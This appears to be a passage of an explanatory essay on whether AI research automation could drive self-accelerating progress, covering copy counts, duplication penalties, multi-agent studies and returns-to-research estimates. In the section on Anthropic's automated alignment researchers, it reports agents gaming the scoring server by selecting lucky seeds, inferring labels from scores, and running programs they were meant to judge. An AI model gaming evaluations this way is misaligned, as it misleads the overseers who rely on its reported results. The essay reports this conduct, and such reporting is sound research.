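Inheriting earlier results can make a difficult task easy without making each new advance easier than the last. Sunehag illustrates this with a program that reports whether a growing list of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Starting from scratch with a list of 100 digits takes 101 steps. If the program has kept its answer for the first 99 digits, it needs only 2 steps to read the new digit and update the answer. Handling every length from 1 to 100 takes 5,150 steps without stored answers and 200 with them. But each new digit still takes 2 steps, no matter how many the program has already processed. Sunehag calls this pattern *cumulative deepening*.

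Sunehag sets a stricter criterion for recursive self-improvement. Every generation of AI must help build a successor that needs less work than it did to achieve a further gain of similar size, or that achieves a bigger gain with the same resources.

Under Sunehag's accounting, the next improvement takes less work than the last only if the savings from inherited knowledge grow by more than the difficulty does. Suppose an improvement would take 1,000 hours from scratch, but inherited knowledge saves 600, leaving 400. The next improvement would take 1,500 hours from scratch. If inherited knowledge now saves 1,000 hours, the work still rises to 500. The savings would have to exceed 1,100 hours for the second improvement to take less time than the first.

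This means researchers could test Thorstad's fishing-pond argument by measuring whether better models, data and tools save more work than the growing difficulty adds. Sunehag's paper contains definitions and proofs but no measurements of today's models. The AIDE² ignition test addressed a similar question for one agent, but its result was inconclusive.

Successive generations also can't keep reducing the number of steps needed for an improvement of a given size forever. If it takes 100 steps at first and each generation saves at least one, the number can fall at most 99 times before it reaches a single step. After that, a successor can count as better at improving only if it makes larger improvements. Sunehag adds that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more total work, if enough people and machines share their results and work in parallel.

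## Do many copies that share what they learn make faster progress?

It takes years to train each human researcher. But once a laboratory has trained a model that can do research, it can run as many copies as its chips can support.

### How one model becomes a workforce

The chips that train a model can later run many copies of it, because training requires enough computing power to process a huge amount of text quickly. A training run that processes 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, for example, handles about 2.3 million tokens a second. Training takes roughly three times as much calculation per token as running the finished model, since the training program also has to work out how to change each weight. The same chips could therefore run the finished model at about 7 million tokens a second, enough for about 70,000 copies each writing 100 tokens a second.

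Suppose a laboratory has a larger cluster that performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process it, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition.

- 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second ÷ 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token = 2 × 10⁸ tokens a second
- 2 × 10⁸ tokens a second ÷ 100 tokens a second per copy = 2 million copies

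This calculation leaves out several constraints. If each copy also read ten tokens for every token it wrote, and reading a token took as much computation as writing one, the cluster could run only about 180,000 copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* therefore models the time for reading and writing separately. Chips also have to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often limits writing speed more than arithmetic does, and long contexts increase the computation needed for each token. The laboratory will also want some of the same chips for experiments, training and customers.

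One copy can also do more or less work than one human worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* divides the tokens that OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. It estimates about 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI could already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. That forecast assumes that algorithms first become much more efficient.

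Even a small share of such a workforce would be large compared with today's. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind current progress. One per cent of the two million copies would be 20,000.

### How copies can pool what they learn

Developers already pool learning across copies whenever they train a large model. Each group of chips holds an identical copy of the network and processes different text. The training program averages the changes that each group calculates, then applies the average to every copy. One copy may have processed French novels and another physics papers, but both finish the training step with the same weights.

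This needs fast connections, because a full update is as large as the model itself, which took 160 seconds to send in the earlier trillion-weight example. Copies in distant data centres therefore can't exchange full updates after every step. They can compress their updates or send them less often, but the longer the copies train apart, the more their updates conflict. If one copy's work raises a weight by 0.02 and another's lowers it by 0.02, averaging leaves the weight unchanged and may lose what both copies learned. As of 2026, averaging is routine within a training run, but using it to combine what working agents learn on different jobs is still experimental, because their weights normally stay fixed while they work.

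*Merging* combines models after they have trained separately, often by averaging their weights. Developers commonly merge fine-tuned versions of the same base model, for example one trained on mathematics and one on programming. The method usually fails for networks that started from different random weights, because weights in the same position may serve different functions in each network. Even with a shared starting point, the merged model can be worse at each speciality than the model trained for it. Merging the experience of thousands of long-running agents is experimental.

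Shared notes are the quickest method and are already routine. An agent writes down a result, and every other agent can read it seconds later without any training. The size of the context window and the quality of the search limit how much agents can use. *MonoScale* (2026) describes a ten-agent team that had to check what a picture in a scientific paper showed. Without a useful memory, the program that assigned the work gave the check to an agent that searched text. With the same tools and a useful memory, the program found a note that the image agent could read pictures inside papers, and the team succeeded.

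Retraining on every copy's results puts the lessons into the weights, so later copies don't have to look them up. In reinforcement learning, for example, many copies can attempt tasks at once, and training uses all their successes to update the weights. Laboratories do this routinely when they make a new model. Retraining takes much longer than sharing a note, and someone has to filter out bad results.

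### The duplication penalty

If two researchers spend a month on the same idea without knowing it, they make one month's progress between them. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and represent it with an exponent, λ. When the number of researchers working in parallel grows by a factor of *N*, progress speeds up by a factor of *N*^λ. A lower λ means that more of the added effort is lost to duplication.

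With λ = 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times faster. With λ = 0.5, they make it only ten times faster, because the square root of 100 is 10. With λ = 0.2, the gain is about 2.5 times. If two million copies, each as good as a person, replaced 2,000 people, the staff would be a thousand times larger, but with λ = 0.5 progress would be only about 32 times faster.

A laboratory could avoid some of the penalty by running fewer, faster copies. The example cluster could produce the same number of tokens with 200,000 copies at 1,000 tokens a second each. If λ = 0.5, having a tenth as many copies cuts the rate of progress by a factor of 3.2, but each copy works ten times faster, so progress is about 3.2 times faster overall. This calculation ignores time spent waiting for experiments. Hardware also limits how fast a single copy can generate tokens.

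Nobody has a precise value of λ for human research. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined earlier estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* because those estimates varied too much to show how large the effect was. The effect of duplicated work is hard to separate from other causes. If a field doubles its staff and progress speeds up by only 41%, the reason could be duplicated work with λ = 0.5, but it could also be less able recruits or harder problems.

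Copies could do better than people. A laboratory doesn't have to recruit or train each one, and the millionth copy is as able as the first. A copy can also give another the exact text it has been working from, instead of explaining the project from memory as a person would. But copies of one model are likely to think of the same ideas first and overlook the same mistakes, so their λ depends heavily on how the laboratory divides the work.

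### Do models make the same mistakes?

Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a bug. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they always miss the same bugs, the chance is still 20%, the same as with one reviewer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong on a multiple-choice question. If a question has four options and the models pick wrong answers at random, they will agree a third of the time. The models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were individually more accurate. Some of the extra agreement among accurate models may arise simply because they all prefer the wrong answer that is closest to being right.

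Copies of one model would presumably share even more errors than the different models the study compared, although randomness in their word choice gives them some variety. Laboratories can add variety by mixing models from different developers, but the study's result for accurate models suggests that this will help less as models improve.

Shared errors matter most where no program can check the answer. One example is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating this research could produce convincing results that contain systematic errors. If both agents and people miss these errors, developers will be wrongly confident that a new system is safe. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would make developers more confident without giving them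 better reason to be.

### When does a team of agents beat one agent?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team. In one kind, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. The others had a coordinator, discussion between agents, or both. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets. The table shows average scores on five of the six benchmarks.

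| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The financial tasks were natural to divide among agents. One could read news and regulations, another company filings, and a third could look at operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had no such natural division. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting was necessary, and used up its budget on messages. Teams whose agents worked alone did worst, at 17.0%.

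Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent scored above about 45%, except on the office tasks. The software result is the closest to AI R&D, but each combination of model and team attempted only 20 software tasks.

These results concern how to divide a fixed budget. A laboratory with two million copies would have far more computing power than one with a single copy, so it could finish first even if its copies wasted most of their effort. Kim and colleagues also tested teams of at most four agents on short tasks, whereas a research programme has thousands of separate experiments to run.

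For smaller jobs, one agent can often replace the team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced a group of specialists with one agent that had a library of skills, and the agent performed nearly as well with far fewer tokens. Once the library passed a certain size, the agent became worse at choosing the right skill, mainly when skills were easy to confuse. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that serve users, choosing a team over a single agent needs to be justified with evidence.

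### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Two experiments in 2026 tested teams of AIs on AI research. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves.

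The weak teacher had half a billion weights and the strong student 4 billion. In the main task, the student learned from the teacher's unreliable judgements to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Each training method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the teacher's performance and what the student would achieve with correct training labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 65% scores 0.25.

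Each agent had its own workspace and could post findings to a shared forum, store code for the others, and send predictions to a server for scoring. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, which worked far more hours than two people could in a week and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Some agents exploited this by keeping whichever random starting point happened to score best, or by changing one answer at a time and using the score to work out the correct label. In the coding task, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

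The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and less well to coding, where it scored 0.47. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. A single failed attempt with a weaker method is little evidence about how the best one would do, but it shows that success on small models may not carry over to production models.

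The experiment also gives some direct evidence about agents duplicating each other's work. Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as changing how much weight to give each training example. When the researchers ran another nine without assigned directions, those agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and recovered under 0.7 of the gap, less than three times as much as the human baseline. The agents were equally capable in both runs, so dividing up the search probably accounted for much of the difference, although there was only one team of each kind.

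How the agents shared findings seemed to matter too. In development runs, Wen and colleagues tried a database with keyword search, a search service for agents, and a full copy of all findings in every agent's workspace. The full copy worked best, because agents could come across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for. The researchers didn't compare the three methods at full scale.

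### A second experiment with more tasks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read a prepared review of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted its code and score for the others to build on. Each run lasted up to 48 hours.

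The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

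The methods carried over better than those in April. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. When one team optimised for a single test of resistance to malicious instructions, it closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two similar tests, the gap widened by 11.9% on one and narrowed by 2.0% on the other.

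In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours. Still, a current model improved a stronger one, which is much closer to recursive self-improvement than work on small open models.

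Sharing may have helped here as well. Five agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap when they could see one another's results through a forum and leaderboard, and 17.1% when they couldn't. But each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than the 6.2 percentage points between them.

The August results on variety conflict with those from April. Chen and colleagues gave some teams five different human ideas to start from, one for each agent, while other teams shared one idea or had none. After about 20 attempts, the teams with five ideas were no more varied than the others, and their final results were no better. The agents could see which methods were scoring well and seem to have moved towards them. All the teams also had the literature review, which may have pointed them to good methods from the start. Assigned directions may help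 more when nobody knows which methods are promising.

Neither experiment can give a value for λ, because neither ran the same problem with different numbers of agents. Researchers could estimate it by giving one problem to 1, 10 and 100 copies and recording how long each group takes to reach the same score. If 100 copies need a tenth of the time that one copy needs, λ is 0.5 for that problem. They would have to repeat each run many times, given how much the results varied in August.

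## When does the feedback speed up, and when does it fade?

We can work out what would keep progress accelerating once AI does the research, even without a precise value for λ. Most attempts start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It weighs the extra research effort that better technology allows against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The growth equation

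Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful work a given amount of compute can do. If developers find a way to get the same answers from half the compute, A doubles. Let L be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, Jones's equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

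growth rate = L^λ ÷ A^β

If λ and β are both 1, doubling the staff doubles the software's growth rate. But once the software is twice as good, the same staff can achieve only half the growth rate. A laboratory that relies on people therefore needs more and more of them to keep the growth rate steady, as chip companies did.

If AI does the research, better software also supplies more researchers. A laboratory with fixed hardware can run twice as many copies of a model once each copy needs half the compute. L then grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate varies as:

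A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the *returns to research*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of that input more than doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough to keep up the pace of progress. If r is below 1, the workforce grows too little to keep up that pace.

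Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers rather than increasingly intelligent ones. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the result a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He suggests it may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Growth above and below the threshold

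If λ = 1, parallel researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If r is also 1.25, then β = 0.8 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. Every doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 15%, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The sum 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + ... is about 7.7, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first.

If r = 0.8, then β = 1.25 and the growth rate varies as A^−0.25. Software still improves without limit in this model, but each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. The table shows how many years software takes to reach different levels if the first doubling takes one year.

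| Software level, starting from 1 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 7.3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 1,024 | 24.6 | 10 | 5.8 |
| About 1 million | 164 | 20 | 7.2 |

Duplicated work changes how fast the acceleration builds. If r stays at 1.25 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first.

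### Why the infinite result isn't a forecast

In the r = 1.25 case, the hundredth doubling would take about 35 seconds. By then, software would be 10³⁰ times as efficient as at the start, and a laboratory would have to design, test and install an improvement in less time than many experiments take to start. The equation must stop describing reality long before that. Ord compares this with physics, where an infinite value in a model often marks the point where an effect missing from the model must take over.

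One such effect is delay. The equation treats every improvement as immediately helping with the next, but a laboratory has to build a successor before it can use one. Suppose that software, A, starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² per generation. If the gains feed back continuously, A becomes infinite within the length of a single generation. If they arrive only when each generation is finished, A still grows explosively, from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it always remains finite.

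Ord proves that if AI improves in separate generations, A can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations happen before that date. The time per generation must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit them all in, as in Chalmers's example, where it halves each time. If every generation takes at least a week, A stays finite however large the gains are. Ord thinks it more plausible that growth speeds up while AI shortens the loop, settles into a fast but steady percentage rate when the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off.

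Some measures can become infinite after only a small change in performance. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks completes, on average, 99 tasks between failures. If it stops failing, that number becomes infinite, though its success rate has risen only from 99% to 100%. A claim about infinite growth therefore means little until we know which quantity is growing.

### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can't yet watch AI do all the research on fixed hardware, so they estimate r from the history of human research. If research effort doubles but software keeps improving at the same percentage rate, the extra effort must have exactly offset the greater difficulty of finding improvements. This happens when software efficiency doubles λ/β times, or r times, for each doubling of research effort. Researchers therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth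 rate of research effort over a fairly steady period.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the main published estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used the history of computer chess in Epoch AI's 2024 work on how research produces ideas. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared how fast software had improved in several fields with the growth of research input. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used data from computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for vision and language models.

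| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None listed | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

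Tadepalli calculated the chess range from the standard error that Erdil and colleagues reported. Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. But language models are closest to the case that matters, so the chess result should carry less weight than the language-model result.

All these estimates come from years when researchers' compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have needed the extra compute. If so, r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

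### Why efficiency and capability need separate estimates

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, objects to treating all research labour as interchangeable. In the standard model, a large enough group of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

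He therefore divides AI progress into two parts. *Efficiency* is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can do.

Efficiency alone isn't enough, because people become the bottleneck, like the slow tenth of the program in Thorstad's example. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks and no task can stand in for another, research can expand at most tenfold, even with unlimited compute. If AI takes over half of the remaining tenth, the limit rises to twentyfold. Capability alone isn't enough either, because automating more tasks on fixed hardware only spreads the same AI workforce over more work.

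Tadepalli measures returns separately for efficiency and capability, counting how many times efficiency and the capability ceiling each double when cumulative research input doubles. Both numbers must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating, so whether it does depends on the lower one.

The efficiency figure of 1.07 is efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year divided by growth in laboratory staff of about 2.4-fold a year, with both measured in doublings. Half the weight in the efficiency estimate goes to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of how fast the compute needed for training is falling. These sources disagree badly. The price data alone would give a return of 1.36, and the lowest training estimate would give about 0.1.

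The estimated return also depends on what counts as research input. If it includes compute for experiments as well as staff, input has grown faster, so the same efficiency growth gives a return of 0.80 instead of 1.07.

The capability figure takes more steps:

1. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that it completes half the time. The time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
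2. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute.
3. From how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks, he estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.
4. He assumes that research tasks can partly replace one another, using a value from an economic model of automation, and divides by the growth in research staff.

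The result is 3.45, well above 1, but steps 3 and 4 rest on little evidence. The estimate in step 3 depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than an hour would reduce the capability return to about 1.4, and so would assuming that tasks can't replace one another at all. Making both changes would reduce it to about 0.5.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the inputs' plausible ranges to see how such uncertainties combine. The 95% interval for returns was 0.45–2.52 for efficiency and 0.60–8.22 for capability. The median capability return was 2.01, well below the 3.45 he got from his preferred inputs, because the plausible ranges extend much further below those inputs than above them.

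These intervals matter more than the midpoints because feedback switches from slowing down to speeding up at 1. With λ = 1, an efficiency return of 0.45 means that each doubling takes 2.3 times as long as the last, so progress fades almost at once. At 2.52, all the doublings together take about three times as long as the first. At the midpoint of 1.07, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last, an acceleration that would be hard to notice. The midpoint alone would imply that the feedback just barely sustains itself, but the same evidence allows for a fast explosion or none.

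Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He concludes more firmly that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

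The model assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient worker. It also assumes that experiments use no compute, which leaves out one of the main things that might hold research back.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take a different approach that doesn't require a full theory of how AI does research. They draw AI development as a network of causes and measure the strength of each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in the effect when the cause rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. For example, if 1% better software makes models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable models speed up software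 research by 0.5%, the loop's strength is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Software also affects its own improvement directly, since earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. Progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or compute if this direct effect and the loop add up to more than 1. In the standard model, the direct effect is 1−β and the loop is λ, so this is the same condition as r > 1. The network's advantage is that researchers can add other links and see which ones lack data.

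Nobody has measured one of the most important links in the feedback loop, which is how much more research gets done when models become slightly more capable. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large this effect would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They assume that software efficiency and research input have both tripled each year, which makes the returns to research about 1. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Based on past models, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Those points would have to roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

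They then compared this threshold with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which averages 9% per point, short of the required 15%. Averaging 15% would have required about a ninefold gain.

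That is why they judged that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, because engineers estimated their own gains and the work AI speeds up for them is only part of research.

This conclusion is weakened, though, by the fact that an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made engineers only 1.2 times as productive, the last eight must have added about 16% each to reach four times, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect the effect per point to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

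The threshold also depends on how fast software efficiency is growing. One estimate they cite is tenfold a year for all of AI development, rather than threefold. If research input still triples each year, the returns to research rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for training the largest models would raise it to about 18%. So the main uncertainty is the same one Tadepalli found. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

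Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI may improve some parts of the software much more than others, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, its efficiency can at most double. Progress then depends on the parts that AI can't improve. Models could also get rapidly better at AI research but not at other work, which is the gap between Chalmers's G and H.

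More capable models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models more capable. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop couldn't do so alone, but it is slower because companies have to earn or raise the money and then build the hardware.

### When small gains multiply

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the threshold with a *reproduction number*, much as epidemiologists do for a disease. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, a small improvement in AI builds up if it leads to a larger one by the next development cycle.

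Burtsev's number is χa/σ, where a is how much a small gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, review and the other steps of development, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a gain could raise productivity by 6%, but only two-thirds of that benefit survives and further progress becomes 5% harder, the number is 4/5 and the effect shrinks with each cycle. If the whole benefit survived, the number would be 6/5 and the effect would grow. With no losses or delay, and with constant λ and β, the number equals r.

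In this model, how fast progress moves is separate from whether it amplifies itself. A laboratory that doubles its staff and compute moves faster, but it uses up the easy discoveries faster too, so the reproduction number stays the same. A laboratory can also pass the threshold without anyone noticing, because gains build up slowly when the number is barely above 1.

Delay again limits the speed. If the number is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, its effect can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 a year, an increase of 44%. More staff can't raise that limit unless they also shorten that delay.

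Burtsev also considers several laboratories together. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But if each also gets an effect of 0.4 from the other's discoveries, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs, the combined number is 1.1. This makes precise Hanson's idea that progress might compound across many inventors rather than inside one machine. Estimates for a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

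A self-amplifying period can end on its own. If the current approach to AI has some practical limit, progress gets harder as developers approach it, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another period of growth. Burtsev offers the model as a way to identify what to measure and has not estimated the reproduction number for any real laboratory.

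### What if AI takes only the easy gains?

All the models so far describe the state of software mainly by how advanced it is. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, also keep track of which discoveries remain. They compare AI agents to robots in an orchard, which pick quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high branches. People are slower but can reach every apple. If h is the share of apples within the robots' reach, the share left unpicked is:

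h × e^(−human effort − robot effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

Each kind of effort here is spending multiplied by how fast it finds apples. Robot effort appears only in the first term, so robots alone always leave at least 1 − h of the apples. If they can reach 60% of the apples, 40% remain no matter how many robots the owner sends.

Now suppose people pick 10% of the remaining apples each month. If robots first pick every apple within their reach, the unpicked share falls from 100% to 40%, which would have taken people nearly nine months. After that, people go on picking 10% of what remains each month. The laboratory stays about nine months ahead of where it would have been, but its rate of progress hasn't changed. A new generation of agents with a longer reach would bring another jump.

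This fits the results of several experiments. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a program that trains a small language model. It found about 20 that helped, cutting the training time by about 11%. AIDE²'s successful rewrites also became rarer as its run went on.

A public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible shows which gains AI could not yet make. Competitors have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. Muon, a training method invented by people, cut the time by 21%, while two recent contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1% each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because people started when there were more improvements left to find. But Cunningham and Shetty describe the AI contributions as standard techniques, such as replacing slow code with a faster library.

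On a loose reading of such evidence, they estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to well-studied problems, and in another passage about a month. Running the agent again adds less, because the first run has already made the easy gains. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are out of date, though the explanation for diminishing returns may still hold.

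The apple-picking model can also produce an explosion. In a second version, the robots grow taller by eating the apples they pick. If 10 centimetres of extra reach brings in enough apples to make the next robot 12 centimetres taller, and that robot gains still more, growth sustains itself. If it brings in enough for only 8 centimetres, growth fades. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just above the robots' current reach, which can change with height. A loop could therefore fade after the first easy gains and take off again later, if a new generation came within reach of many more discoveries.

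### Telling a one-time speed-up from self-sustaining acceleration

AI can give a laboratory a one-time gain, make its research permanently faster, or make that research keep accelerating. Only the third is self-sustaining acceleration, and it can produce the smallest gains at first. The table shows the total number of doublings in software efficiency for each case, compared with a laboratory whose software doubles in efficiency once a year.

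| | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| One jump worth two doublings at the start | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Research permanently twice as fast | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Self-sustaining, with r = 1.25 and λ = 1 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 17.1 |

After two years, the laboratory with self-sustaining acceleration is barely ahead of the one with no help. A company that reports a doubling of its research speed may therefore have a larger immediate gain than self-sustaining acceleration would bring, but a smaller long-term one. A permanent speed-up can still be dramatic. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

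Rising growth rates aren't conclusive evidence of self-sustaining acceleration either. Growth speeds up while people hand over more of the work to AI, even if it will settle at a new steady rate once the handover is complete. Growth in staff and compute can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that would continue if staff and compute stopped growing. No leading laboratory is likely to test this by holding them fixed.

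Researchers can still estimate the strength of the loop from smaller comparisons, such as how much more research the same staff complete with a new model than with the previous one. Ord points out that even a good estimate describes only the present, because returns may later rise above 1 or fall below it. He recommends also tracking how the returns are changing and how long each generation takes, and suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

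## Could computing power, experiments or data hold the process back?

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. It is the rule behind Thorstad's example of a program that runs only ten times faster when nine-tenths of its work becomes instant. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

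Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend four of them planning, writing code and analysing results, and six waiting for models to train. If AI does the researchers' work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over six weeks, so research goes only 1.66 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would raise this to 1.67.

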